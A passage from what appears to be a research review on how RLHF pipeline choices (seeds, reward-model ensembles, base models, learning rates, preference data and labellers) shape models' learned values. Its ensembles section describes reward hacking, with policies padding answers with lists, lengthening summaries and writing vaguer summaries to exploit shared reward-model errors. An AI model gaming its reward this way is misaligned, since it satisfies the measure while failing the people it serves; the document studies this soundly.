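If two models each have an error of 0.20 and the average of their predictions has an error of 0.19, their disagreement is 0.04. If averaging does not reduce the error, the models must agree. Eaton and colleagues use this relationship to prove that independently trained models of several types come to agree when increasing their size further would barely reduce their error. The guarantee covers new inputs from the training distribution, so it does not apply to the unusual responses that a policy may learn to write during RLHF.

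### What ensembles fix and what they miss

If reward models make different errors, combining their scores should cancel some of those errors. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in their pretraining seeds or only in their fine-tuning seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, the median, the minimum, or the average minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement. How they combined the scores made little difference, and the plain average usually performed best or nearly best.

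When a single 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, a larger reward model trained on the same data scored that summary above an ordinary one 85.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.3 per cent when an ensemble of models with different fine-tuning seeds picked the summary, and to 90.0 per cent when the models had different pretraining seeds.

In RLHF, ensembles helped most when the KL penalty was weak. The following scores are for assistant policies trained with the smallest reward models, and the larger reward model again did the scoring. The ensembles here averaged their members' rewards.

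| Strength of the KL penalty | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The larger reward model was trained on the same data as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors. A separate language model that had not seen the preference data also favoured the ensembles, but it detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

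Ensembles did not prevent reward hacking when all their members made the same error. On the assistant task, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data contained a list. After RLHF, about half of the policy's responses contained one, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

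The reward models in each ensemble shared their preference data, architecture and training method, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that they all extrapolated in the same wrong way. High agreement between seeds therefore shows that a result is reproducible under one training setup, but that setup can still produce the same error every time.

### Ten scores from one network

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports large disagreements among ten reward models trained on the same combination of eight public datasets. The paper describes the models as independently trained, but an appendix shows that they differ only in their output layers. The researchers partly trained one reward model based on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, then added nine more output layers, froze the rest of the network and trained only the ten output layers. Each output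 layer has 2,048 weights and computes its own score from the same internal features.

For the preferred responses in four parts of RewardBench, the variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4, a typical spread of about 2 points. Banerjee and colleagues found that the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses also varied considerably, so the models differed by more than a constant. However, this does not rule out differences of scale. If one model's scores were twice another's, the gaps would differ even though both models ranked all responses identically.

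These ten models probably disagree less than they would if they didn't share a network. They could only weight the same features differently, while models with separate fine-tuning, and especially separate pretraining, could learn different features.

But another problem may make the measured spread too large. Banerjee and colleagues trained the output layers for 2,060 steps at a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and then declined. With their optimiser, this training can move each weight by only about 0.01 in total, while random initial weights in a layer of this size are typically around 0.02. Much of the spread could therefore be left over from initialisation. Because the two problems bias the figure in opposite directions, it is not a reliable estimate of how much fully retrained reward models would differ.

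Their proposed remedy, variance-aware training, can use any estimate of uncertainty. It multiplies the KL penalty for each response by the variance σ² of its score, so that the policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π₀ is the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy gives two responses equal probability, and they score 2.0 and 1.5. With an ordinary penalty of strength 1, the best policy gives them 62 and 38 per cent. If the first score has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, variance-aware training reverses the order, to about 29 and 71 per cent.

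Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 small policies with each method, using a separate reward model as the true reward. With ordinary training, 29 per cent of the policies ended up worse than the starting policy, compared with 5 per cent for variance-aware training. The average true reward was about the same for both methods. Part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty, because variances averaging more than 4 hold the policy closer to its starting point than the ordinary penalty does. A comparison with an equally strong uniform penalty would show how much the information about uncertainty contributes.

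### Equally accurate reward models can teach differently

Reward models with the same accuracy can also differ in how quickly a policy learns from them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to reward variance, the variance of the scores that one reward model gives to a policy's different responses to the same prompt. This differs from the variance in the previous section, where several models scored the same response.

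Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of three responses. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. Both models rank the responses in the same order, so they have the same accuracy, but the first model's scores have 400 times the variance. RLHF makes a response more likely when its score is above the average for the prompt, so nearly equal scores give the policy little to learn from.

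Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

In the example, the minimum time is about seven times as long with the second model. They also prove that, for a simplified type of policy, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models work well for training and others work badly.

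The researchers tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They made a copy with the same rankings but smaller gaps between scores, which reduced the reward variance from 0.256 to 0.111. The copy was still perfectly accurate, but training with it raised the policy's true reward more slowly than training with much less accurate reward models. After one pass through the data, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate but raise the true reward slowly, so the negative correlation is not a general rule.

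Accuracy still matters, because a reward model that trains a policy quickly but ranks outputs incorrectly leads to reward hacking sooner. The average of accuracy and reward variance predicted the increase in true reward better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy is also enough for some uses, such as best-of-n selection, where only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always the best choice.

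Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, and Razin and colleagues found that different policies learned best from different reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results in RLHF. It advises developers to adopt the recipe behind a top-scoring reward model instead of the model itself. However, the seed experiments suggest that repeating a recipe may reproduce a reward model's accuracy without reproducing how it scores unfamiliar responses.

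### Seeds as a measure of noise

More recent studies have repeated parts of these experiments on newer models, usually with three to five fine-tuning seeds. *ActiveUltraFeedback* retrained a reward model with five seeds and tested it on RewardBench 2. The overall score varied by about 0.011, but the score on questions with several equally correct answers varied by 0.072. Across five runs with the same seed, that score varied by 0.008, so the larger variation came from the seed rather than small differences in how the hardware ran the calculations.

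*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) examined policies instead of reward models. It repeated each training run with three seeds and measured how much the models' political preferences changed. DPO generally made these preferences less sensitive to the seed. Reinforcement learning may add its own randomness, because the policy learns from responses it samples during training, and those samples depend on the seed.

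Seed spread determines how large the effect of any other pipeline choice has to be before anyone can detect it. If the standard deviation between seeds is s, and researchers train n models for each of two options, the difference between the two averages has to be larger than about

2 × s × √(2/n)

to stand out from the noise. With one model per option, the threshold is 2.8 standard deviations. With five it is 1.3, and with 20 it is 0.6.

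Variation between seeds can hide a real improvement. On the assistant task, the average accuracy of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models rose from 68.5 to 69.2 per cent when the size increased from 770 million to 3 billion parameters. Because of this variation, a developer who trained one model of each size would find the smaller one more accurate about one time in six. Comparisons of learned values could be even less reliable if seeds affect those values as strongly as they affected gender associations in BERT.

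Results from only a few seeds can be inconclusive even when they all favour the same method. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) includes a small experiment comparing two ways of choosing prompts for DPO. One method did better in all three seeds, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average difference of 0.023 runs from about −0.02 to 0.07. Adding more prompts cannot replace training more models, so the paper recommends deciding in advance what size of effect would matter and calculating the number of seeds needed to detect it.

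Most developers start from a base model that someone else has pretrained, so they can vary only the fine-tuning seed. They may therefore seriously underestimate how much reward models differ by chance. With the 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries, 11 per cent of the gain from selection disappeared when measured by reward models with the same pretraining seed, compared with 24 per cent when the pretraining seeds differed. A developer who compares two base models, each from a single pretraining run, cannot tell how much of the difference would also appear between two runs of the same base model.

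## How much do the base model and the training recipe change the learned values?

Of all the pipeline choices, the base model has the most direct evidence that it affects learned values. Christian and colleagues compared public reward models built on different base models, checked whether the base models themselves differed in the same ways, and then trained their own reward models to rule out other explanations. Most evidence on the rest of the training recipe, such as the learning rate, is about accuracy rather than values.

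### Ten public reward models

As described earlier, Llama-based reward models favoured agency words and Gemma-based ones favoured communion words. Across the 54 prompts, this difference had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, which Christian and colleagues call a medium effect. If the results follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a randomly chosen result from the higher-ranking family is higher than one from the other family about 61 per cent of the time, so the two families overlap a good deal.

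Two of the four Gemma-based reward models were successive versions of the same model, and the developers also used different data and training methods, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the base model.

### The same difference in the base models

Christian and colleagues next examined two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, before any reward-model training. They calculated the probability that each model would answer the same prompts with each of 82 agency and communion nouns. Llama again ranked agency nouns higher for the positive prompts and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, with the reverse for the negative prompts. This pattern appeared in both the pretrained versions, which had only learned to continue text, and the instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained to act as assistants.

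This test used words chosen in advance, so it could not show whether agency and communion are among the largest differences between the two models. For that, the researchers compared the models on every token they share, using the algebra behind DPO. One can treat Llama as if someone had fine-tuned it from Gemma and ask what reward would have produced the change. Up to a constant, the answer is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. The plain log-ratio is misleading, however, because it can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore multiplied it by the token's average probability under the two models, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

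score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. If Gemma answers "Love" with probability 0.60 and Llama with probability 0.15, the score is ½ × 0.75 × log(0.25) = −0.52. A junk token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has an unweighted log-ratio of 13.8, but its weighted score is only 0.000007.

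To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition". The weighted log-ratio between the copy and the original was highest for those ten words.

Among the 85,517 tokens scored between Gemma and Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, and only a formatting mark for bold type scored lower. The contrast between the two words is therefore among the largest differences in how these models answer the question. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion.

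The gap between the two words generally grew with model size, and Christian and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect increases too. But the score also depends on how confident the models are. If a larger Gemma model puts more of its probability on "Love", the gap widens even if its ranking of the words stays the same.

A reward model no longer has the layer that produces word probabilities, so the difference must carry over through its remaining internal features. Christian and colleagues leave open how this happens.

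### Training reward models that differ only in their base model

For the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. The comparisons came from two non-overlapping collections, Skywork and Unified Feedback. Every 1,000 training steps, they saved a copy of the model and used it to score its whole vocabulary.

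With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved copies, then levelled off without closing. The first pass through the data did not end until about step 4,800, so repeated comparisons did not cause the levelling off.

The comparisons moved the two models toward each other. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision".

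Other parts of the rankings kept changing after the gap had settled. At step 4,000, the Llama-based model's ranking had a Kendall's τ of about 0.75 with its final ranking, so roughly one pair of tokens in eight was not yet in its final order. For the Gemma-based model, τ was about 0.85, or one pair in 13. The median for a category of words can therefore stay stable while the ranks of individual words change a lot.

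More preference data reduced the gap left after training, while its source had little effect. Christian and colleagues conclude that it takes about 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. That is more than twice the size of the NVIDIA dataset described earlier.

Two further results suggest that 100,000 comparisons is not a general threshold. In an exploratory extension, reward models based on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. Their gap with the Llama-based models did not narrow during training on Skywork, and it remained with 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback.

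The second result comes from two public reward models, one based on Gemma and one on Llama. Rui Yang and colleagues trained both on 632,000 comparisons and then on Skywork, and the gap between them was still large. The first stage of training included a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that preserves the model's ability to generate text. It may also preserve the base model's values. However, the two models differ from the others in data as well as loss, so the comparison does not isolate the regulariser. The ten public reward models also included some by the same developers, so this result is not a fully independent confirmation.

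### A partial multiverse

The experiment can be read as a small multiverse in which most of the choices have only one option.

| Pipeline choice | Options in the experiment |
|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and, in the extension, Qwen2.5 3B |
| Source and number of comparisons | Skywork: 77,000. Unified Feedback: 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 |
| Loss | Bradley-Terry |
| Fine-tuning method | Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged |
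| Learning rate | 0.00001 |
| Epochs | Two |
| Batch size | 16 |
| Seed | Fixed |

Christian and colleagues trained each base model on all five datasets, which gives ten universes for Llama and Gemma together, or 15 including Qwen. They did not test every data source at every size. Skywork appears only at 77,000 comparisons, and Unified Feedback never appears at that size. Their finding that the source matters little therefore depends on comparing datasets of different sizes.

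Larger datasets also meant longer training. With two epochs and a batch size of 16, a dataset of 13,000 comparisons gives about 1,600 training steps, and one of 106,000 gives about 13,000. The gap may have shrunk because the comparisons were more varied or because the models trained for longer. Training on the smaller datasets for more epochs would help separate the two explanations.

The experiment kept the other settings fixed, so it cannot show whether the effect of the base model depends on them. LoRA, for example, restricts how far a model can move from its starting point, so full fine-tuning might close the gap with less data. A higher learning rate might do the same.

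The researchers fixed the seeds so that others could reproduce the runs, but they do not report repeating any run with a different seed. It is therefore unclear how large a difference between two models must be to exceed the noise. The gap as a whole is still unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared with several datasets, in public reward models and in the base models. The figure of 100,000 comparisons is much less certain, since it depends on one run for each amount of data.

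"Base model" also covers many choices. Llama and Gemma differ in pretraining data, architecture, tokenizer, size and the training that turned them into assistants. The experiment shows that swapping one for the other changes the learned values, but not which of these differences is responsible.

### From single words to full answers

Christian and colleagues acknowledge that one-word answers restrict the questions they can study. In response, they cite the 54 prompt variants and the search for longer answers, both of which have the weaknesses described earlier. The training curves are even narrower because they track answers to a single prompt.

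The reward models they trained were also small. They respond by pointing to the public reward models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, and to the log-ratios for models of up to 70 billion. These results are good evidence that the difference exists in larger models, but they do not show how much preference data a larger reward model would need to overcome it.

A third limit is that the experiment covered only agency and communion. The public reward models also differed on the five moral foundations, but of those, only care showed the expected reversal between positive and negative prompts.

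*RewardBench 2* provides some evidence from full answers. In a test described in its appendix, reward models ranked eight language models' answers to each of 977 prompts. Reward models based on Llama, Qwen or Tulu (a family of open models built on Llama) ranked answers from their own base model or its relatives higher than the other reward models did. The quality of the answers cannot explain this, because all the reward models ranked the same ones. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it appeared with both training datasets in the test. This confirms that the base model affects scores for ordinary answers, but the preference may be for a familiar style, so the test does not show that the base model affects which values the reward model learns.

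### Learning rate, epochs and starting point

*RewardBench 2* also trained 120 reward models with different learning rates, numbers of epochs, base models and datasets. Some of these models form a complete grid of three learning rates and three numbers of epochs, with the same base model and data. The table shows average benchmark scores.

| Learning rate | One epoch | Two epochs | Three epochs |
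|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

A second epoch helped at the two lower learning rates and hurt at the highest. This partly contradicts the reason Ouyang and colleagues gave for stopping after one epoch.

The learning rate accounts for 82 per cent of the variance in these nine scores, the number of epochs for 3 per cent, and their combination for 15 per cent, which here also includes any noise from seeds. Without the highest learning rate, the learning rate and the number of epochs account for about 49 per cent each. The apparent importance of a choice thus depends heavily on which options the researchers include. A learning rate of 0.00002 is well within the range developers might consider, as it is only twice the rate Christian and colleagues used.

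The starting model also affected the scores. Reward models built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored at most 64.9, compared with 68.2 to 68.7 for those built on three successive stages of Tulu and 72.8 for those built on Meta's own instruction-tuned version. Between the first Tulu stage, supervised fine-tuning, and the second, DPO, the score for factual accuracy rose from 73.3 to 75.2, but the score for safety fell from 89.8 to 86.0.

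Developers cannot choose a base model for its values alone, because the reward model also has to work with the policy. Training a Tulu policy with a Llama-based reward model that had a benchmark score of 72.9 raised the policy's average on nine tests only from 54.1 to 54.5. A Tulu-based reward model with a score of 49.8 raised it to 60.2.

These scores measure how often a reward model picks the right answer and, in one category, how it handles several right answers. Even the safety category measures agreement with a fixed standard for when to refuse. The scores don't show whether a higher learning rate or a second epoch makes a reward model favour freedom over love. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that a reward model's benchmark rank does not predict its gender or occupational bias. Leading models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but favoured gender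 and occupational ones, and these opposite tendencies cancelled out in the combined scores.

### Explicit and implicit rewards

Developers can also choose between an explicit reward model, which has its own scoring layer, and an implicit one, as in DPO. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that implicit reward models were consistently less accurate than explicit ones on new data.

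In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and explicit reward models from six base models, with three seeds each, using the same data and loss. The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones on paraphrased or translated responses, but as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code.

Razin and colleagues found that implicit models can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. They tested this with a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, in which a route must visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit models told right from wrong routes 99.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the explicit ones, but never produced a correct route.

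The better explanation is that the two types learn from different information. An explicit model's score depends on internal features, which tend to be similar for responses with similar meanings. An implicit model's score depends more on the exact words, so training that raises one response's score may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. The experiments measured only accuracy, but this mechanism suggests that learned values could differ too. For example, an implicit model might learn to reward "freedom" more than "liberty". A multiverse analysis that included both types would need to test each value with several words or phrasings.

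### Value trade-offs during preference training

Other researchers have measured the values of policies directly. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the conflict between honesty and kindness. They told a model how many stars out of five a speaker would give a friend's cake, poem or presentation, and asked which of eight descriptions, such as "terrible" or "not amazing", the speaker should use.

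They interpreted the answers with a psychological model of polite speech, which gives each description a total utility:

U = ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pre × U_pre

U_inf is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the true rating. U_soc is the average rating the listener would infer, since people like to hear that their work is good. U_pre reflects how well the description conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights ω show how much each goal counts.

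If a cake deserves one star, a speaker could call it "terrible" or "not amazing". A listener who hears "terrible" infers one star with probability 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars on average. For "not amazing", those figures are 0.3 and 2.4. If we ignore the third goal and give information a weight of 0.8 and kindness 0.2, "terrible" has a utility of 0.06 and "not amazing" has −0.48, so the speaker says "terrible". With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the utilities are 0.63 and 0.96, so the speaker switches to "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues did the reverse, estimating the weights from the descriptions a model chose.

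The experiment had eight universes, one for each combination of two base models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both instruction-tuned), two feedback datasets and two training methods. The methods were DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did under every combination of dataset and method, and the difference lasted until the end of training. Both base models also put more weight on information after training on UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, than after training on HH-RLHF, which emphasises harmlessness.

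This resembles the finding of Christian and colleagues, but it concerns the policy's base model. Every PPO run used the same finished reward model, ArmoRM, which its developers built on Llama 3 and trained on parts of both datasets. Changing the dataset in those runs changed the prompts and the fine-tuning examples but not the reward model, so the experiment may understate how much the feedback data matter.

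The base model did not dominate on every measure. After PPO, all four combinations of base model and dataset had about the same projected balance of honesty and kindness, whereas after DPO, Qwen's projected balance was almost entirely honesty and Llama's was more mixed. The PPO policies may have ended up similar because they shared a reward model. The error bars cover three wordings of the scenarios, not repeated training runs, so differences between seeds could also contribute to these results.

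### Which training stage sets the values?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how fine-tuning on example answers and later training on preferences each changed the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on topics such as immigration and abortion. They saved copies of each model during training, collected answers to 550 questions, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

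Supervised fine-tuning on example answers had a large, early effect. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. These shifts matched the leanings of the training examples, as 72 per cent of the relevant ones in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences, so that preference training probably influenced the Llama model too.

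Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on preferences with PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that does not compare the policy with a starting model. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive stance changed when they used the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
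| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

They describe these changes as minimal, which is fair for abortion but less so for climate change, where two of the methods produced shifts of 0.20 or more. They attribute the generally small changes to standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected responses mostly differ in style and length and seldom in stance.

To test this explanation, they generated pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive response was always preferred, DPO raised the probability of supporting immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. With UltraFeedback, PPO had moved this stance more than DPO did. The effect of the training method therefore depends on the data, and a study with only one dataset could find a larger effect for either PPO or DPO.

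Bhatia and colleagues attribute the result for PPO to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. But they did not examine the reward models that PPO used. Those reward models may have learned the intended stance without the policy following it, or they may not have learned it well.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* describes a similar pattern in much larger models. The researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the released versions. The fine-tuned and released versions had very similar results on tests of moral dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating at programming tasks. Google DeepMind cautions that this may not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

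Murthy and colleagues emphasise the base model and Bhatia and colleagues emphasise supervised fine-tuning, but the two studies started from different kinds of model. Bhatia and colleagues started from pretrained models and ran the first round of fine-tuning themselves. Murthy and colleagues started from models that Alibaba and Meta had already fine-tuned, so the base-model effect they report includes the effect of that earlier training. The reward models of Christian and colleagues also started from instruction-tuned models, although the same differences in agency and communion were already present in the pretrained versions. Training reward models from both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of each base model would show how much the instruction tuning adds.

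## How much do choices about preference data and labellers change the learned values?

A reward model starts with its base model's values, but preference data can reverse some of them. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) measured this in *SEAL*, using two public reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Both models learned from the same three datasets, covering tasks such as summarising and following instructions, but only one also learned from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness.

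The researchers had the language model GPT-4 Turbo check the texts in 160,800 of these comparisons for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. They then fitted a regression to each reward model's scores:

score of a text = constant for its prompt + sum of β for every feature the text has + error

β, called the feature imprint, estimates how many points a feature adds when all the other features stay the same. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the reward model trained without HH-RLHF and 2.09 in the one trained with it. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 without HH-RLHF and 0.81 with it. Christian and colleagues found that the source of the comparisons had little effect on the gap between two base models, but they didn't measure how much a dataset changes a single model.

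With HH-RLHF, the share of its pairs that the reward model ordered as the labeller had done rose from 57 to 74 per cent.

| | Agrees with the labeller after adding HH-RLHF | Disagrees after adding HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed before | 48% | 8% |
| Disagreed before | 26% | 18% |

The reward model still disagreed with the labellers on 26 per cent of the pairs, but not all of these are errors. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so the reward model's 74 per cent agreement may be close to the highest achievable. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses as equal in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73 per cent of the pairs. Where it rated one higher, its choice matched the labeller's in 86 per cent of the pairs that both reward models ordered as the labeller did, but in only 34 per cent of those that both ordered the other way. Many of the disputed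 labels may therefore be noise, although GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models could also share a bias.

HH-RLHF resulted from many decisions about labellers and labels. Few studies have varied those decisions separately, and the best of them trained policies with DPO or examined the labels instead of training explicit reward models.

### Who labels

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, trained Llama models on judgements from different groups in PRISM, a dataset that records labellers' demographic details. They selected one group by sortition, the kind of lottery used to fill citizens' assemblies. This group approximately matched American adults on seven attributes, including age, religion and education.

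| Training data | Labellers | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Everyone, weighted by their chance of selection for a panel | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| PRISM's own representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 |
| One panel selected by sortition | 145 | 5,737 |

GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions about 75 principles that a representative group of Americans had helped to write. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the one trained on the panel beat the one trained on everyone 61.8 per cent of the time. The model trained on weighted data did so only 52.0 per cent of the time.

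Sana and colleagues take these results as evidence for representative panels, but the gap between the two figures suggests that something other than demographics explains the panel's advantage. They prove that the weighted objective equals the panel objective averaged over all the panels the lottery could select, so both methods represent the same population. If demographics explained the advantage, weighting should have produced most of it too.

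Repetition may explain the result. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model trained on each comparison about 20 times instead of twice. However, the ranking stayed the same when the researchers shortened its training so that its parameters changed no more than those of the other models. These 145 people may also have happened to suit the test. The confidence interval for the 61.8 per cent, from 60.2 to 63.4, covers variation between questions but not between panels. Training on several panels from the same lottery would show how much the result depends on the draw.

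In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. To compare social groups, they then trained seven language models on equal amounts of data from different groups and had GPT-4o-mini score their outputs.

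Men rated the same responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. Each effect was limited to the quality being rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

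People within the same demographic group often disagree, however. Agreement on toxicity within the groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9 per cent when the model allowed traits to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27 per cent. Two panels with the same mix of ages, genders and political views could therefore still teach a model different values.

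*Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a dataset with labels from both crowdworkers and experts, and finds that even two experts who judged the same item disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time. Yet the two groups' labels produced exactly the same ranking of a set of language models, because individual disagreements largely average out in a ranking of a few models. A reward model learns from the individual labels, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that the two groups would teach it the same values.

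Developers also choose how much to instruct labellers. Ouyang and colleagues told theirs how to rank helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, whereas Anthropic says it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what is helpful or harmful (quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, 2025). Both approaches are defensible, but the choice may not be arbitrary, because it partly decides whose intuitions count.

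### Which scale they use

Ali and colleagues also converted their five-point toxicity ratings into three-point and two-point versions. Fine-tuning reduced toxicity by 0.242 with the five-point ratings, 0.225 with the three-point ratings and 0.198 with the two-point ratings. The difference between the five-point and two-point results is 0.044, slightly more than the difference between women's and men's ratings. But the two-point version left out neutral answers, so its smaller reduction may come partly from having less data.

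Whether people rate responses separately or side by side may matter more. In a test in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people scored responses from 1 to 7, either one at a time or in pairs. The two methods gave inconsistent results for 58 per cent of 500 pairs. Some of these conflicts may be ties, since two responses rated separately can easily get the same score. The researchers suggest that people also pay attention to different qualities when they can compare responses.

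People seem to agree more when they compare options side by side than when they rate each one separately. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) studied aesthetic judgements and found that correlations between each person's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. People also used the rating scale very differently, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5 and the share of ratings at either end of the scale ranging from 10 to 81 per cent. Comparisons avoid this problem, but they do not record whether both options were good or both were bad.

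### Which labels to discard

Developers often remove labels that seem unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels do not reflect any preference. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical response differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 cases the exchange gave people nothing to have a preference about. In another 14, the person had probably weighed legitimate considerations differently each time. For example, one person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54 points.

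The paper's most prominent result is that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This figure comes from the PluriHarms ratings. It concerns how harmful a prompt is, not which of two responses is better, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data. They obtained it as follows:

1. Calculate how inconsistent each of the 100 raters is, and divide them into a more consistent and a less consistent half.
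2. Repeatedly draw five raters for each prompt, and classify the prompt by majority vote, with 50 points as the threshold for harmful.
3. Compare the classifications when the five come from all the raters, only from the consistent half or only from the inconsistent half.

Drawing only from the consistent half of raters, rather than from everyone, changed the classification of 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 per cent. Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. The reported figure of 18.6 per cent seems to come from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 per cent. Li and colleagues also say that filtering shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but this is the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Even 11.3 per cent is probably higher than in an ordinary dataset, because Li and colleagues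 deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

The measure of inconsistency has a problem of its own. It groups prompts by theme, such as child safety or privacy, and calculates for each person

inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / average variance in random groups of that person's ratings

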